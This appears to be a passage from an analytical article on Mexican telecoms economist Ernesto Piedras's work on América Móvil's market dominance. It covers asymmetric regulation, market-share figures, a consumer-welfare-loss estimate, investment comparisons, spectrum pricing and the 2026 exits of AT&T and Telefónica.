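In *Competence in Telecommunications Infrastructure?*, an undated TVyVideo text, Piedras reported that 54.9% of Mexicans could get fixed fibre service from only one operator, almost always Telmex or its northern subsidiary, Telnor. Richer municipalities could have three or more. He recommended unbundling and wider use of the state electricity company CFE's fibre network, which had the second-largest coverage. Both would let competitors reach customers without paying for another network, which is hard to justify in places with few customers.

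In February 2017 the IFT finished its review. It kept most of the special rules, strengthened many of them, and ordered Telmex and Telnor to move their wholesale business into a separate company with its own management, though under the same owner. The IFT wanted to stop Telmex from favoring its own retail arm over the rivals that rent its lines.

América Móvil said it would challenge the decision. According to the OECD, the company argued that the new obligations violated its licences and undermined legal certainty. It also said that there was already "effective competition" in fixed and mobile service, and that the IFT had not assessed the market properly or considered how much it had changed since 2014. More broadly, critics of asymmetric rules argue that they can protect inefficient competitors at the expense of customers, who would do better if every company had to compete on the same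 terms.

The case is stronger for mobile service, where prices had fallen below the OECD average and two large international companies were competing with Telcel, but weak for fixed service, where many households had no alternative. The IFT also treated the two markets differently. It decided to set all of América Móvil's wholesale prices for fixed service, but let the company set its own for mobile service, except for interconnection and roaming.

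## Market analysis and columns, 2018 to 2026

After the IFT's 2017 review, Piedras kept writing about América Móvil and much the same rules, but he became more pessimistic. Around 2017 he had credited the reform with part of the fall in prices. By about 2019 he thought that prices had almost stopped falling and that the company's market share was rising again, a trend The CIU calls reconcentration.

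### The columns

Piedras writes magazine columns and articles for the trade press. Several of his columns in Etcétera, a Mexican magazine about the media, date from late 2019 and early 2020, judging by the events they discuss. One covers the mobile market in the third quarter of 2019, another covers the 2020 federal budget, which Congress had just approved, and a third covers almost six years of asymmetric regulation, which began in 2014. It is unclear when Piedras started writing for Etcétera and the business daily El Economista, or how often his columns appear in either.

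Most of the *Etcétera* columns are about telecoms. They cover the legal meaning of preponderance, the smartphone market, and the deadline for Telmex and Telnor to complete their separation. One is titled "Telecom: decadencia competitiva" ("Telecoms: competitive decline"). A few range more widely, including one on access to water and one on a decision by Britain's National Security Council, probably about the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

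### Was América Móvil regaining ground?

Piedras set out the argument in an instalment of TVyVideo's *CIU Analysis* on consumer welfare. The instalment is undated, but its data run to 2018, so it is probably from 2018 or 2019. He divided the years since the reform into two phases. Between March 2014 and July 2016, telecoms prices fell by 24.2%, and mobile prices by 40.9%. Between 2016 and 2018 they fell by only 2.0%. He also reported that América Móvil had gained share in the three most recent quarters.

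He gave three causes for the early fall, in order of importance:

- The new legal framework ended charges for domestic long distance, higher prices for calls to other networks, and the fee for completing calls on América Móvil's network.
- AT&T entered the market with aggressive pricing.
- Asymmetric regulation helped a little, but the authorities had applied it only in part and had reversed some of it, including the zero interconnection rate.

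The zero interconnection rate, an asymmetric rule, appears under both the first cause and the last, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. Counting the rate under one cause rather than the other could change how much credit the asymmetric rules deserve.

The slowdown is well supported, and Aradillas-López's later study also found that the savings from the reform stopped growing after 2016. But the price index fell 2.0% while most other prices were rising, so telecoms still became cheaper in real terms, and "stagnation" slightly overstates the problem.

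The claim about market share has a mixed record. According to the OECD, América Móvil had 64.9% of mobile lines in 2016. Gutiérrez (2026) gives the CRT's more recent figures in *Telcel se acerca otra vez al 60% del mercado móvil*, in the magazine Expansión.

| Share of mobile lines | First quarter of 2024 | End of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telcel (América Móvil) | 56.8% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
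| AT&T | 15% | – | 16.3% |
| Telefónica (Movistar) | 15% | – | 13.8% |
| Bait | 9% | 11.8% | 6.5% |

By the end of 2024, Telcel had lost more than any share it regained around 2018, and it was ten points below its 2016 level. The warning was therefore wrong as a forecast for several years. It fits the period since 2024 better, as Telcel gained 4.2 points in five quarters. Most of that gain came from Bait, Walmart's mobile service, which lost 5.3 points. Bait rents capacity on other companies' networks. AT&T's share was higher in early 2026 than two years before.

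Telcel's recent gain may also come partly from its rivals losing more little-used lines. El Financiero's *Menos líneas y ventas de Movistar y AT&T rediseñan al sector* (2026) reports that mobile lines fell by 3.8% in the year to September 2026, to 151.3 million, while revenue rose by 6%. The newspaper attributes the fall in lines to regulation and fewer free services. Many of the lost lines evidently brought in little money. If Telcel's rivals had more such lines, Telcel's share would rise even if it won no customers from those companies.

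Piedras often measures América Móvil's market share by revenue, which the legal test for preponderance does not count. Around 2019 he put the company's share at two of every three pesos in the sector. Revenue gives less weight to cheap or idle lines, but it also rises with prices, so a company can gain revenue share while losing customers.

### The welfare-loss estimate

In the same text, Piedras estimated that weak competition was costing Mexican consumers 225,323 million pesos a year, or 1.1% of GDP. He said The CIU had used the OECD's method and sources to update the OECD's 2012 estimate of 284,720 million pesos, or 1.8% of GDP.

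The estimate measures lost consumer surplus. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. When a company with little competition raises its price, consumers who still buy pay more, and others buy less or give up the service. In the table's example, which is invented and not The CIU's own calculation, a competitive market would sell 10 million monthly phone plans at 100 pesos each.

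| | Competitive market | High price | After a price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a plan, pesos | 100 | 150 | 130 |
| Plans sold, millions | 10 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Extra paid on plans sold, million pesos | 0 | 400 | 264 |
| Lost on plans not sold, million pesos | 0 | 50 | 18 |
| Total loss, million pesos | 0 | 450 | 282 |

At 150 pesos, 8 million customers each pay 50 pesos more than the competitive price, or 400 million in total. Another 2 million go without the plan. They valued it at between 100 and 150 pesos, so they lose 25 pesos each on average, or 50 million in total. Cutting the price by 13%, to 130 pesos, reduces the combined loss by 37%, because the loss depends on the gap between the actual and competitive prices. A moderate fall in prices can therefore greatly reduce the welfare loss.

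Piedras reported that the loss had fallen 38%. This is true of the loss as a share of GDP, which fell from 1.8% to 1.1%. In pesos, the loss fell only 21%. The two peso figures imply a GDP of about 15.8 trillion pesos for the earlier estimate and 20.5 trillion for the later one, so a percentage point of GDP was worth more pesos in the later estimate. Neither peso figure is adjusted for inflation.

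Most of the loss in the invented example is a transfer of 400 million pesos from customers to the phone company. Only the 50 million lost on unsold plans benefits nobody. If the real loss divides similarly, ending the overcharge would not make GDP 1.1% larger. Piedras compared the OECD's 284,720 million pesos with the output of the car industry, mining and livestock farming, and with several federal budgets. These comparisons give a sense of scale, but they compare a sum that is partly a transfer with the value of what industries produced.

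The weak point of the estimate is the competitive price, which nobody can observe. If The CIU used other OECD countries as its benchmark, mobile service should have added little to the loss, because it was already cheaper than the OECD average by 2016. Most of the 1.1% would then have to come from fixed lines and broadband, which is possible, but Piedras did not break down the total by service.

The OECD's original work also had critics. In the title of a 2013 article, *La propuesta de la OCDE de cartelizar las telecomunicaciones en México*, Sidak accuses the organisation of proposing to turn Mexican telecoms into a cartel. The direction of The CIU's estimate is believable because prices fell and people used their phones more, but the exact figure is much less reliable.

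### The investment comparison

Piedras made a related complaint about investment in a second instalment of TVyVideo's *CIU Analysis*. It is also undated, but probably from 2019, because it refers to Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president and uses 2017 data as the latest available. Piedras argued that operators normally invest in proportion to their size. América Móvil took two-thirds of the sector's revenue but made only about a third of its investment.

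| Company | Share of the sector's investment, 2017 | Investment as a share of the company's revenue, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Televisa | 32.6% | 38% |
| América Móvil | 32.2% | 11.2% |
| AT&T and its predecessors | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| Megacable | 7.4% | 23.3% |
| Telefónica | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Others | 6.0% | – |

The 2017 figures show that América Móvil's competitors together invested about four times as much per peso earned as it did. The company's five-year average is less certain because the sentence that gives it is garbled in the English text. That text also describes Televisa's 38% as almost four times as high, which would put América Móvil's average closer to 10%.

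One objection is that a newer or smaller network needs more capital per peso earned. Suppose two companies cover the same towns and each spends 10 million pesos a year on masts and equipment. If one has revenue of 100 million pesos and the other 40 million, they invest 10% and 25% of revenue. Those ratios are close to América Móvil's and AT&T's, yet neither company in the example is neglecting its network. AT&T's figure also includes the years just after it bought Iusacell and Nextel.

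Piedras himself gave some support to this objection in an article on network infrastructure, where he wrote that competitors' fixed networks fell far short of América Móvil's coverage. Companies still building their networks would likely spend a larger share of revenue than one that finished much of its network long ago. Televisa now faces a similar problem. El Financiero's *Televisa requerirá fuerte inversión en la red 5G para competir* (2026) reports that the company is taking over AT&T's mobile business and will need to invest heavily in 5G to compete with América Móvil.

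Piedras concluded that more competition was the best way to raise investment, because América Móvil's competitors invest the most. Telefónica was an exception: it was far smaller than América Móvil but invested the same share of its revenue, so neither being small nor competing with América Móvil forces a company to invest heavily.

Service quality would be a better test of whether América Móvil was investing too little. Piedras mentioned areas of Mexico that still had only second-generation (2G) mobile service, and said América Móvil's competitors were leading the effort to switch 2G off. He did not say how many people lived in those areas or whether the competitors served them better. The investment ratios show that América Móvil could probably have afforded to spend more, but they do not show that its network was worse.

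### Spectrum prices and the move from the IFT to the CRT

In these years, Piedras wanted the authorities to enforce existing measures that give rivals access to América Móvil's infrastructure. He has also called for cheaper spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile operators need a government licence to use.

Piedras discussed spectrum with El Cronista in late 2025, soon after the CRT replaced the IFT. The CRT had just announced that spectrum in Mexico cost 7% less than the world average. He answered that Mexican spectrum was the most expensive in the world once all the charges were added, whatever "magic" sums the authorities presented. He said the finance ministry was clearly in charge and needed the money. He also objected to the government's excise tax on telecoms, which treats an essential service as a luxury.

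The newspaper doesn't give the calculation behind either claim, so they are hard to compare. They may be based on different figures, such as the price of a licence alone and its price with later fees and taxes. The CRT also said that a new law on fees would bring discounts of up to 50% in 2026. That suggests the government saw some case for lower prices, even though the regulator considered existing prices competitive.

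Piedras asked why nobody was buying spectrum, and why everyone was leaving, if it was so affordable. Movistar had returned its frequencies and agreed to use AT&T's network until at least 2030. High fees are a plausible reason, but so is weak competition, which Piedras had blamed for years. The two can also combine. If Telcel and AT&T paid the same fee for the same amount of spectrum, AT&T's cost per line would be about 3.6 times Telcel's, based on their market shares in early 2026. A discount for all operators would therefore save the smaller ones more per customer.

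His remarks are only a limited guide to his view of the IFT's abolition. He traced the use of telecoms to raise revenue to Vicente Fox's presidency (2000 to 2006), long before the CRT. José Otero, a telecoms analyst formerly with the industry group 5G Americas, told the same newspaper that spectrum had been overpriced for 20 years, including under the IFT. If they are right, an autonomous regulator did not prevent the problem, and restoring one would not be enough to solve it.

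Other specialists are more worried about the loss of autonomy. Gutiérrez (2026), in *La salida de AT&T y Telefónica abre paso a un mercado*, reports warnings that the new authorities depend on the government and have limited technical capacity, which could make it harder for competitors to enter the market and for consumers to get protection.

The future of the special rules is also unsettled. In *AT&T pide a la CRT reglas que eviten mayor concentración de Telcel*, Gutiérrez (2026) reported that AT&T told the CRT in July 2026 that new legislation had changed several of Telcel's obligations as preponderant operator. AT&T asked for rules against further concentration in the coming 5G spectrum auction. In November, Martínez (2026) described preponderance regulation as a pending issue for both the CRT and the CNA, the competition authority, in *Regulación de preponderancia en telecomunicaciones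 es tema pendiente*. By then, the debate had widened to include new competitors and digital platforms.

### The departure of AT&T and Telefónica

By late 2026, Telcel's two large foreign competitors were selling their Mexican businesses. Televisa and its partner, Fintech Holdings, were to take over AT&T's. The sales cast doubt on the hope that foreign investment would create lasting competition, and they give some support to Piedras's old warning that the early gains might not last.

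The sale to Televisa does not in itself make the mobile market more concentrated, since it mainly replaces AT&T with a new owner. Televisa also owns a large cable business, so unlike AT&T, it could sell mobile service together with internet and television. The outcome depends largely on whether Televisa invests as heavily in mobile as it did in cable.

América Móvil expects Televisa to be a serious rival. Its chief executive, Daniel Hajj, expected more competition in mobile service after the purchase, according to El Financiero's *América Móvil, de Carlos Slim, ve a Televisa como ‘competidor fuerte’* (2026). His comment fits the company's 2017 argument that it already faced effective competition, though he was not responding to Piedras. América Móvil has an interest in that view because strong rivals weaken the case for special rules.

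### Phones, streaming and AI

The CIU's recent work also covers smartphones and pay television. In undated press releases, the firm estimates that Mexicans buy about 32 million new smartphones a year for 142 billion pesos, or roughly 4,400 pesos each. It calls the smartphone market highly competitive. It also describes a crisis in pay television as viewers move to streaming, which would make América Móvil's exclusion from that market matter less.

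An unsigned line in the same releases describes AI as one of the most influential technologies of the century, but no column or interview from 2023 to 2026 has been found in which Piedras gives his own view of AI.
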